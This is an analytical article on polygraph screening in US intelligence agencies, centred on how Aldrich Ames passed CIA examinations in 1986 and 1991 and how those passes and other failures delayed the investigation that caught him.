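# Spies who passed polygraph examinations and the cost of false reassurance

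## How security agencies use the polygraph and what a pass means

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure or pulse while the person answers questions. An examiner studies the recording and infers from the pattern whether the person was lying. American intelligence agencies use the polygraph largely for screening, which means they test applicants and employees routinely, without a particular incident to investigate. Examiners ask, among other things, whether the person is spying, and some spies have answered no and passed.

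Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then to Russia from April 1985 until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrested him on 21 February 1994. He passed two CIA polygraph examinations in those years. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, spied for the Cuban government from the mid-1980s until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She passed a Defense Department polygraph examination in 1994.

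Failing to detect a spy is harmful in itself. A pass does further harm if people who hear of it then look less closely at the spy. The potential for this further harm depends on what a pass means and what other evidence the agency has.

### From the charts to a finding

In a polygraph examination, two rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen record breathing, two metal plates on the fingers detect sweating, and a cuff on the arm tracks the heart and blood pressure. Examiners explain the sensors to the examinee in roughly these words, following the National Center for Credibility Assessment's *Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES)* (2016), a manual from the government's polygraph school. Each sensor draws a line, and the lines together make up the chart.

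None of the polygraph's readings measures lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, accepted that fear of being judged deceptive tends to change them. So does anxiety about taking the test, which honest people have too. A reaction to a single question is therefore almost meaningless unless the examiner has something to compare it with.

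In a comparison question test, the examiner compares reactions to two kinds of question. A relevant question addresses the matter at issue, for example "Have you provided classified information to any unauthorized person?" A comparison question asks about a lesser misdeed that nearly everyone has committed, such as "Did you ever cheat in school?" In the interview beforehand, the examiner steers the examinee towards answering no to the comparison question, so that even an honest employee is probably telling a small lie, or is at least unsure. In theory, an honest employee worries more about the comparison question, while a spy worries more about the relevant one. In a variant called the directed lie, the examiner tells the examinee to lie about something trivial. An older format uses neutral questions, such as "Is today Friday?", and the examiner looks over the whole chart for stronger reactions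 to the relevant questions.

The interview takes up most of the session and lasts from half an hour to two hours or more. The examiner goes through the questions in advance, so the questions about espionage come as no surprise. The examiner usually also gives a demonstration, in which the examinee picks a number and denies having picked it, and the examiner identifies the lie. This is meant to convince the examinee that the instrument works, and the National Research Council noted that some demonstrations involve deceiving the examinee.

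Under the counterintelligence rules in the National Center for Credibility Assessment's *Federal Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Examiner Handbook* (2006), the examiner scores each of the three kinds of tracing from minus three to plus three at each relevant question. The score is positive when the reaction to the neighbouring comparison question was larger and negative when the reaction to the relevant question was larger. Examiners normally run the questions three times, so each relevant question gets nine scores, which add up to a total between minus 27 and plus 27. A total of minus three or lower on any question is a "significant response", or a fail. A pass requires plus three or higher on every question. Any other result is "no opinion", or inconclusive, and the examiner may run the questions a fourth and fifth time to try to settle it.

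Under these rules, someone who reacts to nothing scores zero and does not pass. To pass, a spy has to react more strongly to the question about cheating in school than to the one about espionage, either because the spy really is calmer about espionage or has found a way to produce the reaction. The thresholds come from a 2006 edition, and the CIA trained its own examiners, so the thresholds are a guide to the kind of judgment that cleared Ames and Montes but may not be the exact figures their examiners used.

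If the first chart shows a reaction to a question, the examiner asks what might explain it, rewords the question to set that explanation aside ("Other than what you have told me...?") and tests again. The examiner can repeat this until the reactions stop. This is a sensible way to treat an honest employee who is worried about a minor indiscretion, but it also allows a dishonest employee to pass by giving a plausible explanation for the reaction.

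A pass is an examiner's finding that the charts did not indicate deception. The handbook uses "no deception indicated" only for examinations about a specific issue, and uses the more modest "no significant response" for a passed screening examination.

### Why screening is harder than investigating an incident

Police departments use the same instrument after a crime, when the task is easier because they can ask about a specific act. A question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a true answer that both the examiner and the suspect understand. If investigators have kept some details of the crime secret, they can also run a concealed information test, in which they list, for example, five ways into a burgled house and see whether the suspect reacts to the one the burglar used. An agency screening its staff cannot use this test because it has no known event with unpublished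 details to ask about.

Screening tests ask broad questions such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee of twenty years may not know the answer, because a remark to a spouse or a vague phone call might count. The National Research Council found no stable agreement in any agency on what should count as a yes, and noted that people may believe they are lying when their answer is factually true. A broad relevant question also starts to resemble a comparison question, which weakens the contrast between the two that scoring depends on. For reasons like these, the Council judged that screening is almost certainly less accurate than incident testing.

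The second difficulty is that guilty people are rare. The share of those tested who are guilty is called the base rate, and for spies in a cleared workforce it is presumably well under one in a thousand. Almost every result will therefore be a pass, whether the test is good or bad. The Defense Department's figures for fiscal year 1993, which the American Polygraph Association (1994) printed in its journal, illustrate this. They exclude the National Security Agency (NSA) and cover the counterintelligence-scope polygraph, a screening examination limited to espionage, sabotage, terrorism, and unauthorized foreign contacts or disclosures.

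| Outcome, fiscal year 1993 | People |
|---|---|
| Non-deceptive | 17,164 |
| Made a relevant admission, then resolved by further testing | 729 |
| Deceptive, with or without an admission | 40 |
| Inconclusive | 22 |
| Could not complete the examination | 15 |
| Total | 17,970 |

If the 729 are counted as eventually cleared, 99.6 percent of those tested passed. One would expect that rate whether hardly anyone was spying or there were a few spies and the test missed most of them, and the totals cannot show which was true. The department attributed the low rate of deception to the polygraph's deterrent effect. That may be right, but the department could have cited the same rate even if it were wrong.

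### The checks around the test

The polygraph was one part of a larger system, described by the Joint Security Commission (1994). The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had convened the commission in June 1993 to simplify government security. According to *Personnel Security*, the chapter of its report on clearances, a person who needed Top Secret access underwent a background investigation covering the previous ten years. Investigators checked national and local police records, wrote to former employers and supervisors, ran a credit check, and interviewed the subject, references and neighbours. They reinvestigated people cleared to that level every five years, reviewing much of the same information.

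Agencies used the polygraph at different stages of vetting. The CIA and the NSA tested applicants near the start, with a "full-scope" examination that added crime, drugs, alcohol, money and mental health to the espionage questions. The Defense Department tested people it had already investigated and cleared, when they needed access to certain programmes. Sullivan (2017), a former CIA examiner, writes in *CIA and the Polygraph* that the agency formalised periodic retesting in 1975, using only counterintelligence questions and aiming to retest employees every five years. The CIA never had enough staff to keep to that schedule, and many employees took only their entry test in their whole career.

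Whether these checks could catch a spy who had passed depends on where their evidence comes from.

| Check | Source of the evidence | Independent of the polygraph? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry or repeat polygraph | The subject's reactions and admissions | No |
| Personal history form and subject interview | The subject's own account | Only partly: a good liar can tell the same story twice |
| Police and employment records | Files that other people keep | Yes |
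| Credit and other financial checks | Lenders, banks, property records | Yes |
| Interviews with neighbours and references | People who know the subject | Yes |
| Supervisors' reports | People who watch the subject work | Yes, if the reports reach the security office |

A security check can depend on the polygraph in practice even when the evidence it looks for is independent of the test. A search can reveal that an employee bought a house with cash whatever the polygraph result, but someone has to order the search, and a pass may persuade an official that it can wait.

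The independent checks had problems too. In the Ames case, information held by one office did not reach the people making decisions in another, and no polygraph result contributed to that failure. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) records that CIA security staff wrote memoranda about his drunkenness at Christmas parties in 1973 and 1974, and that his supervisors apparently never learned of them. In Mexico a decade later, a supervisor recommended that he be assessed for alcohol abuse. Nobody told his next managers, who gave him a post in Soviet counterintelligence. The routine background investigation of February 1983 had found that he was a social drinker who became "a bit enthusiastic".

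### Two errors and two reactions to a pass

Suppose an agency examines 1,000 employees, two of whom are spies. (The numbers are invented.) The examiner flags 20 people: one of the spies and 19 honest employees. The 19 honest employees are false positives, and the spy who passes is a false negative.

Before the test, the chance that any given employee was a spy was 2 in 1,000, or 1 in 500. One of the 980 who passed is a spy, so the chance for each of them is now 1 in 980. A pass has roughly halved an already small chance. Treating all 980 as cleared would be false reassurance, because the security office would be lowering its suspicion by more than the test's accuracy justifies.

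Suppose the spy who passed is later due for reinvestigation, and an overworked official puts off the credit check because the polygraph was clean. This is an example of displacement, in which officials weaken, delay or omit other checks because someone passed a test or because they expect the test to settle the matter. An agency can know that its test is imperfect and still cut the budget for financial checks because it has a polygraph programme. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could create "a false sense of security" and lead agencies to relax reinvestigations and everyday vigilance, but it did not measure how often this happened.

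### What officials thought the polygraph was for in 1994

The Joint Security Commission delivered its report on 28 February 1994, one week after Ames's arrest. The commission had done its work before the case became public, so the report is a good record of what officials believed until then.

The Commission wrote, in a chapter that the American Polygraph Association reprinted, that the polygraph's validity in screening was "yet to be established". It recommended keeping the programme anyway, mostly because the examination got people to talk, and it considered an admission in the interview more likely to be the important result than anything on a chart. It also credited the polygraph with some deterrent effect. It found that the polygraph had become "the single most important aspect" of employment and personnel security at the CIA and the NSA.

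If a polygraph examination is valuable for the admissions it produces, then a pass without admissions is worth very little, and a competent spy will get that result. Anthony Lapham, one of the ten commissioners, wrote a separate statement because he thought his colleagues were too dismissive of the charts. He considered the polygraph far more accurate than chance. Yet he too called false negatives inevitable and accepted that "conceivably even a trained foreign agent" would pass.

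The Commission also passed on a list of benefits from a September 1993 CIA study. The study found that, because of the polygraph, the agency could forgo random drug tests for its staff, run minimal internal security checks on its information systems, use fewer physical security measures at home, and move classified information around the building more freely. The CIA was counting the replacement of other safeguards as a benefit.

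Dropping some of these checks may have been reasonable. Drug use was among the subjects that produced the most admissions in examinations, so there was a case for dropping urine tests. The case for dropping computer checks was weaker, because they monitor what employees do with secrets after the examination and are needed to catch spies who have passed. However, the list is a claim about general policy and does not show that a check on any particular spy was skipped.

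The Commission warned that, as budgets fell, agencies might rely on the polygraph at the expense of thorough investigations and financial checks, making it more likely that spies would be hired or continue spying. To limit over-reliance on individual results, it recommended that no agency disqualify a person over chart reactions alone without first trying to resolve the concern by independent means. It proposed no equivalent rule for people whose charts were clean.

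## How Aldrich Ames passed in 1986 and 1991

Ames reacted to a relevant question in both of the polygraph examinations he passed while spying for Moscow. Each time, the examiner noticed the reaction, but it was gone by the end of the testing. To explain why he passed, we therefore have to look at how the examiners handled the reactions as well as what the instrument recorded.

Most of the public evidence comes from a report that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published in November 1994, eight months after Ames's arrest. The committee relied heavily on an investigation by the CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz. Some details come only from Ames, whom Hitz called "not the most trustworthy of witnesses".

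### The examination of 2 May 1986

By the spring of 1986 Ames had been selling secrets for a year. He was finishing an Italian course for a posting to Rome, and the CIA required him to take a routine polygraph before he left, his first since 1976. He later said that when he heard the date he was "very anxious and tremendously worried".

Ames got a note to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and received one back. He described the reply in August 1994, when Dennis DeConcini, the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, interviewed him in jail. The KGB told him to get a good night's sleep, cooperate, build a rapport with the examiner and stay as calm as he could. Ames had thought they might tell him to wiggle a toe or take a drug, and at first he was unimpressed. Then he reasoned that the KGB had put great effort into studying the polygraph and badly wanted him to pass,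 so this was probably its best advice.

The examiner asked about unauthorised contacts with foreign intelligence services, unauthorised disclosure of classified information, and financial irresponsibility. One question was whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" Ames, meaning tried to recruit him. The examiner noted that Ames consistently reacted to that question, and apparently saw no reaction to the other counterintelligence questions.

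When the examiner asked about the reaction, Ames said that he was sensitive about pitches because everyone in his line of work knew the Soviets were out there. The examiner asked further questions, and Ames said that his division made pitches to Soviet officials and that he had been involved in some. He suggested that a recent defector might have made his name known to the Soviets. He also said that he was about to go to Rome and worried that someone might pitch him there.

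The examiner decided that Ames had disclosed his concerns and had nothing more to tell, then repeated the counterintelligence questions, concentrating on the pitch, and this time judged him truthful. The examiner described Ames as "bright [and] direct", and supervisors agreed with the finding. In 1962, another CIA examiner had similarly called him "a friendly, direct type", when Ames was a 20-year-old applicant whose most serious admission was drunkenly "borrowing" a delivery bicycle.

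This was the normal way to deal with a reaction, and it worked for Ames because his explanations were plausible and partly true. He did work on recruiting Soviets, and he was going to Rome.

It was also odd that Ames reacted to the pitch question, because he had approached the KGB himself, by handing in an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington. Nobody had pitched him in the ordinary sense, so his "no" may have been truthful. The chart could not show whether he reacted because the question came close to his real secret or for one of the reasons he gave.

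### The two sessions of April 1991

By the autumn of 1990 the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, the unit responsible for finding spies inside the agency, had doubts about Ames's money. Its investigators wanted a new polygraph and background investigation but were afraid of alerting him. They decided to wait for his next five-year polygraph, due in 1991, because it would look routine.

On 5 December 1990 the Center sent a memorandum about Ames to the Office of Security, which ran both polygraphs and background investigations. The memorandum, which the Senate committee printed with some deletions, listed a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage, a Jaguar worth about $49,500 and three large bank transactions. It also listed possible innocent sources for the money, including an inheritance and his wife's family in Colombia.

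The Office of Security finished its background investigation on 12 April 1991, the day Ames took his polygraph. Colleagues had told the investigator that Ames lived well beyond a government salary and had reportedly paid cash for his house. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The polygraph examiner did not have these findings, and no rule required anyone to pass them on. The examiner and the polygraph supervisor knew of some question about unexplained wealth, but neither could recall seeing the December memorandum or discussing its contents.

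Ames brought up his finances himself. According to the committee's narrative, he said in the interview before the test that his mother-in-law had provided most of his money. He also mentioned Colombian property and a few small investments that had done well. Ames recalled that the subject came up later that day, after the examiner had told him there was a problem with his answer about foreigners. During the test, the examiner asked the usual question of whether he was concealing any financial difficulties from the agency. Ames said no and showed no sign of deception. The question was suited to finding employees in debt, and Ames could answer it truthfully because the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million by May 1989.

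He also showed no reaction when the examiner asked whether he was working for a foreign intelligence service. He did react when asked whether he was concealing contacts with foreign nationals, and was still reacting after several hours of testing. The examiner stopped, recorded the test as incomplete and told him to come back, which was standard practice.

Ames returned four days later, and a different examiner tested him. This time he showed no deceptive reaction to any question, including the one about foreign nationals. The second examiner noted that his responses were generally much weaker than in the first session, asked no further questions about money, and passed him. The first examiner wrote in the file that Ames was probably not a spy, but added, "I am not 100% convinced because of the money situation."

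Ames responded less in the second session, which is a reason to be wary of it. Weak responses to all the questions are poor evidence that a particular worry has gone away. Under the 2006 scoring rules, a nearly flat chart would be inconclusive, though the public account does not give the CIA's scores for Ames.

### Two accounts in the same Senate report

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave conflicting accounts of these examinations in its factual narrative and its conclusions. In the conclusions, it wrote that Ames passed "with relative ease" and gave two examples of questions he had answered "without showing signs of deception". One of them was the question about foreign contacts, which had kept him in the examination for hours.

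| Question | Committee's narrative | Committee's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Has a foreign service pitched you? (1986) | "Consistently deceptive responses", then judged truthful | A "slight reaction" |
| Are you working for a foreign intelligence service? (1991) | No reaction | No signs of deception |
| Are you concealing contacts with foreign nationals? (1991) | Deception indicated on 12 April, none on 16 April | No signs of deception |

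The committee's conclusions do not give a year for the last two questions. The accounts may differ because the conclusions describe the official result, while the narrative describes the sessions. The CIA Inspector General similarly left out the first session in 1991, though he accurately reported the Office of Security's finding of "no indications of deception" that year.

The narrative is a better guide than the conclusions because it gives the sequence of events, which makes little sense unless Ames reacted during both examinations. Otherwise, the 1986 examiner would have had no reason to ask extra questions about pitches, and the 1991 examiner would have had no reason to call Ames back. It is unclear how strong the 1986 reaction was. A reader who knows only the conclusions will think that Ames passed easily, and may credit his nerves or training when part of the explanation is how the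 examiners handled the reactions they saw.

### Four explanations

Ames said he used no drugs and no special technique. He followed the KGB's advice, and he knew how the examinations worked. The committee inferred that this knowledge had helped him steer the process away from trouble. When DeConcini suggested that passing was simply a matter of manipulating the examiner, Ames called that exaggerated and said taking a polygraph was like "rolling the dice".

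Officials and examiners offered four other explanations, each implying a different remedy.

| Who offered it | Why Ames passed | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| CIA Inspector General | The 1986 examiner was too friendly, and the 1991 examiners lacked information | Train examiners better, brief them fully and plan the questioning |
| Current and former CIA examiners | Ames did not fear detection, so the charts were invalid | Make the interview less comfortable |
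| FBI, rereading the 1986 charts | The examiner missed some deceptive responses and left another unresolved | Have someone else check the charts, and do not pass a person with an open reaction |
| Senate committee | The agency relied too much on a test that can fail | Give other evidence more weight |

Hitz found that the 1986 examiner had been, in words the committee quoted, "too chummy". He linked this to pressure on the whole programme. From the mid-1980s the CIA was trying to catch up with its five-year schedule. It hired new examiners who needed more supervision, and managers pressed for completed tests. Management had also softened the programme in the name of "customer satisfaction", which Hitz took to mean not offending employees. Under these conditions, an examiner had good reason to accept a pleasant colleague's explanation and move on.

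The Inspector General put most of the blame for the 1991 result on the failure to share information. He thought it difficult to conclude that the polygraph technique itself was inadequate when the examiners had lacked so much information. Both examiners told his investigators that the missing details could have changed their approach significantly. They had an interest in saying so, but the dates support them. By the first session, the December memorandum was four months old, and the background investigation was finished that same day.

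It is harder to say whether a briefing would have changed the result. Ames had expected somebody to ask about the house and had a notarised letter ready that presented the money as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked. A well-briefed examiner might have heard a good story backed by a document, and the memorandum had already named the in-laws as a possible source. But specific questions would have made Ames tell specific lies during the polygraph, and his story could have been checked. He told DeConcini that his wife's family was well known in Colombia for not having money.

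A lack of briefing about money probably cannot explain why Ames passed in 1986. The first colleagues known to have remarked on his spending served with him in Rome, where he arrived two months after the test, and the Counterintelligence Center did not hear of it until November 1989. One warning sign in 1986 was that Ames had stopped filing reports on his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet embassy official who carried packages between him and the KGB. The FBI knew the lunches were continuing and asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports. The only request dated in the public account came in July 1986, two months after the polygraph, so it is unclear whether anyone could have warned the examiner in time.

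Several current and former examiners told Hitz's investigators that the charts had been worthless from the start, rather than misread, because Ames's examiners had been too friendly to make him fear detection. They argued that a person without that fear will not necessarily produce the physical reactions the test depends on.

This explanation fits the theory of the polygraph but little of the evidence from 1986. Ames said he was terrified beforehand, and he reacted to the pitch question. The evidence would fit better if the friendliness had calmed him by the time of the retest. The explanation has more support for 1991, because Ames said his earlier pass had given him confidence. But he also told DeConcini that he had been "much more apprehensive" in 1991 about how closely the agency would examine his results.

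A larger problem is that nobody declared the charts invalid in 1986 or 1991. The examiners reached this diagnosis only after they knew Ames was guilty. If examiners can call a chart invalid whenever a spy turns out to have passed, no miss will ever count against the test. They would need a way to recognise an invalid chart at the time of the test, and they would have to withhold the pass when they saw one.

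The FBI examined Ames's 1986 charts in June 1993 and concluded that the CIA examiner had never resolved the deception on the pitch question. It also saw significant deceptive responses to questions about disclosing classified material, which the examiner had apparently not noticed. The polygraph file contained no sign of further testing or of any explanation for those responses. DeConcini told Ames that the FBI said it would not have passed him in 1991 either.

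By June 1993 the FBI was already investigating Ames intensively, and the committee's account does not suggest that the FBI's examiners read the charts without knowing whose they were. People who expect deception are more likely to see it in an ambiguous chart. The CIA supervisors who approved the result in 1986 expected the opposite because they were reviewing a routine test of a colleague. The disagreement shows that the charts left room for judgement, but it does not prove that the FBI's reading was right. Ames said that these were "polygraphers talking about their charts" and that nobody else could tell.

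The FBI's criticism is stronger on the pitch question, because the CIA examiner recorded Ames's reaction to it at the time. But similar reactions were common among innocent people. Ames said many of his colleagues needed three or four days to get through their tests. In 1988 the CIA investigated another officer in his division who had trouble with routine polygraphs and was spending far more than a government salary. The money turned out to be from a spouse's inheritance. A rule against passing anyone with an unresolved reaction would have stopped Ames, but also many honest officers whose job was to meet foreigners.

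The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted Hitz's criticisms but thought they might not go far enough. It reasoned that if Ames had passed just by being rested, cooperative and calm, better briefings would not solve the problem, and the CIA needed to be "far more circumspect" about polygraph results. The committee made recommendations on both points.

After Ames's arrest, the FBI and the CIA tested him again to find out whether he was holding anything back. He told DeConcini that he had answered truthfully this time, but had failed most of the questions and got inconclusive results on the rest. "I passed when I was lying," he said. If his account is accurate, the polygraph made both kinds of error on the same man. But he may still have been lying in 1994, in which case the test worked once the examiners knew a great deal about him and he had more reason to be afraid. That would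 support the examiners' theory about fear.

### What the CIA could have known before the arrest

In 1991, the polygraph examiners tested Ames without all the information their own office held. The Office of Security had both the memorandum and the background investigation, and postponing the test by a few days would have let the examiners read everything. CIA officials later agreed that the background investigation should have come first. The Counterintelligence Center wanted to keep the test ordinary because unusual questions might have warned Ames. But an examiner who knew about the money could still have asked ordinary questions and been slower to accept the answers.

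The 1986 charts were available for seven years before the FBI looked at them. In that time, a second examiner could have reviewed them, ideally without knowing that the first had passed Ames. The 1991 examiners could also have compared their results with those from 1986, when Ames reacted to a different question about foreigners and gave an explanation that the examiner accepted. The public account does not show whether they did.

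Ames's state of mind was much harder to know. His fear in 1986, the KGB's advice and the confidence he took from passing came out only after he was caught. But the polygraph's general weakness was known in 1991, and the first examiner's note shows that at least one person in the polygraph office did not consider the case settled. That doubt stayed in the file notes. The second examiner reported a pass, which made the investigators looking for a spy less suspicious of Ames.

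## What the 1991 pass did to the search for the spy

In the autumn of 1985, more than five years before Ames passed his second examination, the CIA began to learn that it was losing its Soviet agents to KGB arrests. By the following autumn it had lost nearly all of them. Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had fled to the Soviet Union, could plausibly account for fewer than half of the losses. In October 1986 the agency assigned four people to explain the rest. They mostly analysed the lost cases and drew up no formal list of suspects, and Ames attracted no particular attention until a colleague reported him three years later.

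### From the tip to the arrest

The dates below come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the CIA Inspector General.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | A CIA employee reports that Ames is living beyond his means |
| January 1990 | The Treasury reports three large transactions; the investigator leaves for a two-month course |
| March to August 1990 | The investigator works on other leads |
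| Autumn 1990 | Investigators decide to wait for Ames's routine polygraph |
| 5 December 1990 | The Counterintelligence Center asks for a background investigation and a polygraph |
| 12 and 16 April 1991 | Ames takes the polygraph in two sessions and passes |
| 31 July 1991 | A CIA officer sends a reassuring report on Ames's in-laws |
| August 1991 | A joint CIA and FBI unit puts Ames among 29 priority suspects |
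| Autumn 1991 | Investigators put the Ames inquiry on hold |
| March 1992 | The unit decides to finish the inquiry into his finances |
| June 1992 | The CIA seeks bank and credit card records |
| August 1992 | Investigators match his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official |
| Spring 1993 | The FBI begins an intensive investigation |
| 21 February 1994 | The FBI arrests Ames |

The tip was a good one because the employee knew Ames and his wife well, and knew that her family was not wealthy and that Ames had been in a position to betray the lost agents. An investigator from the Office of Security, on loan to the Counterintelligence Center, soon found that the couple's house had no recorded mortgage. He then left for a training course, and nobody took over the case.

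When the investigator came back, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source about a different suspected spy, and then to Berlin to look into newly opened East German files. In August 1990 a defector said that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s. Investigators spent more than a year on that lead, which counterintelligence officials eventually judged unreliable. The investigator briefly resumed his inquiry into Ames in September 1990 and ran a credit check, which showed nothing unusual but gave him a list of Ames's banks.

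The records that finally exposed Ames showed about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits, none of it from his salary. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings in 1985 and 1986 with Chuvakhin, his go-between at the Soviet embassy. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, investigators could have made this connection at any time since 1986.

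### What waited for the test

The CIA waited about half a year to polygraph Ames so that the test would look routine. Meanwhile, in December 1990, its Office of Security checked his credit union account and found that he had borrowed $25,000 towards his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. In January it sent him the forms for a new background investigation, which started only after he returned them on 4 March.

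A decision about Ames's access was also pending. He was working in the Counterintelligence Center, and according to the December 1990 memorandum, the Center was running out of work it could give him without showing him more secrets. The writer hoped "to at least get Ames through polygraph" before that happened. The writer may have wanted a chance to catch Ames first, or may have thought a pass would make wider access acceptable.

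In September 1991, five months after he passed the polygraph, Ames returned to the CIA's Soviet division, which had forced him out a year earlier. He again had access to its staff and records. The division chief approved the move, but the public account does not give his reasons, so we cannot tell whether the polygraph result influenced his decision.

Secrecy was a sensible reason to keep the polygraph looking routine, but it did not prevent the CIA from getting Ames's bank records. The agency began collecting them in June 1992, apparently without him noticing. On 9 March 1993 he wrote to his Russian handlers, "I have no indications that anything is wrong or suspected."

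Investigators could have asked for the same records when the tip came in, because the legal authority they used in 1992 already existed in 1989. Office of Security officials later said they had not known they could seek records beyond those of the credit union. The plan to use a routine polygraph therefore explains the timing of the test and probably of the background investigation, but ignorance of the law better explains why investigators did not get the bank records.

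### How the result affected the investigators

The background investigation of April 1991 turned up security concerns about Ames as well as gossip about his money. Colleagues said that he had frequent contacts with Soviet and East European officials in Rome, left a safe open when he went home, and used his own computer to write a report on a meeting with an agent. One said that the Soviet division did not trust him. A CIA security officer nevertheless decided that the findings had no counterintelligence implications, and the investigator assigned to the case did not follow them up.

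The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the polygraph for at least part of this. It wrote that the investigator "largely ignored" significant information because Ames had passed, and that the pass made the whole team less suspicious. It also reported that the team thought Ames had received "a clean bill of health", but this referred to the background investigation and the polygraph together, so it is weaker evidence about the polygraph alone. Hitz, the CIA Inspector General, told the committee that the 1991 result had diverted attention from Ames "for a time".

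This is the best evidence of displacement in the Ames case. The background investigation drew on people who had watched Ames at work, and the Counterintelligence Center had asked for it. But the investigator gave Hitz's staff different reasons for not following up on it. He said that he had learned nothing new from it, and that follow-up interviews were unusual and might have alerted Ames.

His explanation is believable about the money, since he had discovered the missing mortgage himself, but less convincing about the open safe and the contacts in Rome. The pass may also have influenced him more than he realised or wanted to admit. The committee gave its judgement about his motives without publishing the evidence behind it. It published no note from 1991 in which anyone wrote that the polygraph had made further work unnecessary.

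The team kept asking where Ames's money came from, but seventeen months after the tip, the CIA had still not checked whether his in-laws were rich. In July 1991 it sent an officer to Bogotá. Relying on very limited information, he reported that the family was well known, politically connected and financially stable, and that it had once donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. The CIA did not ask Bogotá for anything more about Ames until August 1992. The committee later called these efforts "shoddy and ineffective".

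By the autumn of 1991 investigators had three reasons for putting the inquiry on hold. Ames had passed the polygraph, the report from Bogotá supported his story that his wife had a share of a family fortune, and so did some of the colleagues interviewed for the background investigation. But Ames had been telling colleagues that story for years, so some of them may have been repeating what he had said. The employee who made the original report had good reason to think the story was false.

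The committee did not say which of the three reasons mattered most. The Bogotá report was probably the most important, because it seemed to answer the question that still bothered the team after the polygraph. If so, a bad financial check did more to stop the inquiry than the pass did. The pass may still have made investigators more willing to accept a weak report.

### Why Ames remained a suspect

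The month Ames passed, two CIA officers told the FBI they wanted to revive the search for whoever had betrayed the agents. The two agencies formed a joint unit, and by August 1991 it had found 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases. It chose 29 of them for priority attention. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, every member of the unit listed Ames as a suspect, partly because nobody had explained his money. Some were more suspicious of other people.

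One CIA member of the unit compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's activities, which the unit did for no other suspect. On 12 November 1991 the unit interviewed Ames about how his old office had worked. He twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked, apparently to suggest another way the secrets could have got out. This seems to have made the unit more suspicious. Later that year the unit searched the CIA's operational records for his name, which it also did for no other suspect.

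This activity seems inconsistent with an inquiry that was on hold. The hold probably applied mainly to Ames's finances, which turned out to be what mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case*, a news story about the Senate report, pointed out the result: Ames was at the top of the list of 29, but investigators asked for no financial records for ten months.

The joint unit also planned to polygraph everyone on the list of 198 who still worked for the CIA and had not taken a test since 1985. Ames had taken two, so he was exempt. This was a poor rule for finding a spy who had started working for the KGB in 1985, because passing one test after that would excuse him from another.

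The exemption probably made little difference for Ames, since he had passed only four months earlier and might well have passed again. Exempt employees also still faced other checks, as the unit planned to review the personnel and security files of the 29 priority suspects and asked the Office of Security to review everyone else's. The committee did not say how many people were exempt, or whether the unit treated their earlier tests as evidence of innocence.

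### What the 1986 pass did for Ames

Ames's later behaviour fits his claim that passing in 1986 gave him confidence. In 1989 he paid cash for his house. After returning from Rome, he asked his managers for sensitive Soviet cases and said he would like to be the CIA's deputy chief in Moscow.

The only evidence that passing the polygraph made Ames bolder is his own word. He was already reckless before the 1986 test. In June 1985 he carried several pounds of secret messages out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags.

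His own account gives the idea a little more support. He said he might not have approached the KGB in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. If that is true, the prospect of a test could have deterred him, and it would have deterred him less once he had passed one.

### Other reasons the search was slow

Until 1991 the Office of Security had only one junior investigator working on the lost agents, and he was also responsible for every other lead about a possible spy among CIA staff. He was largely self-trained and had little guidance. The CIA Inspector General concluded that understaffing the financial inquiry had by itself delayed the identification of Ames "by at least two years".

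The people running the search were wary of asking the CIA's own financial staff to look at Ames, and warier still of asking the FBI, because they thought outsiders would not understand the culture of the clandestine service. They also feared that a larger team might alert the spy. These concerns help explain why nobody replaced the investigator when he was away.

CIA officers were also more generally reluctant to suspect their colleagues. In 1986 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the CIA's handling of Howard and criticised the Soviet division for its inability "to think the unthinkable", that one of its own officers might be a spy. William Casey, then the Director of Central Intelligence, told the head of the clandestine service that he was appalled, but the search for the other spy does not seem to have changed much.

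The polygraph may have contributed to this reluctance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that once an officer had completed training, a polygraph and an overseas posting, colleagues too often treated him as "a member of the club" and stopped questioning his fitness. A pass could help protect an officer years later, even if nobody looked up the result. But this was the committee's general impression of the service, and it did not trace any decision about Ames to this attitude.

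The KGB also tried to mislead the investigators. In June 1988 one of its officers, acting on its orders, told the CIA that five of the cases Ames had betrayed had failed because the agents or their handlers were careless. CIA staff spent much of the next two years analysing this information. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported another supposed KGB spy in the agency, probably inventing the story, and the joint unit changed its priorities to investigate. Investigators put the Ames inquiry on hold at about the same time, so the pass was not the only thing drawing attention away from him.

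### The colleague who had trouble with the polygraph

The CIA had spent a year investigating the wrong person before it received the tip about Ames. The suspect, an officer in Ames's division, had access to some of the lost operations and had extra money, which came from a spouse's inheritance. The officer also had trouble with polygraphs and had made damaging admissions in earlier examinations, though none was directly about security.

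According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the case "significantly diverted" the investigator who later worked on Ames. The polygraph trouble was only one reason for suspicion. The spending and access would probably have justified an inquiry anyway, so we cannot attribute the whole year to the test.

The CIA moved this officer away from sensitive operations even though the money had an innocent explanation. It let Ames keep his clearance and his post in the Counterintelligence Center without properly checking his explanation for his own money. Their polygraph records may partly account for the difference, but the committee did not say so.

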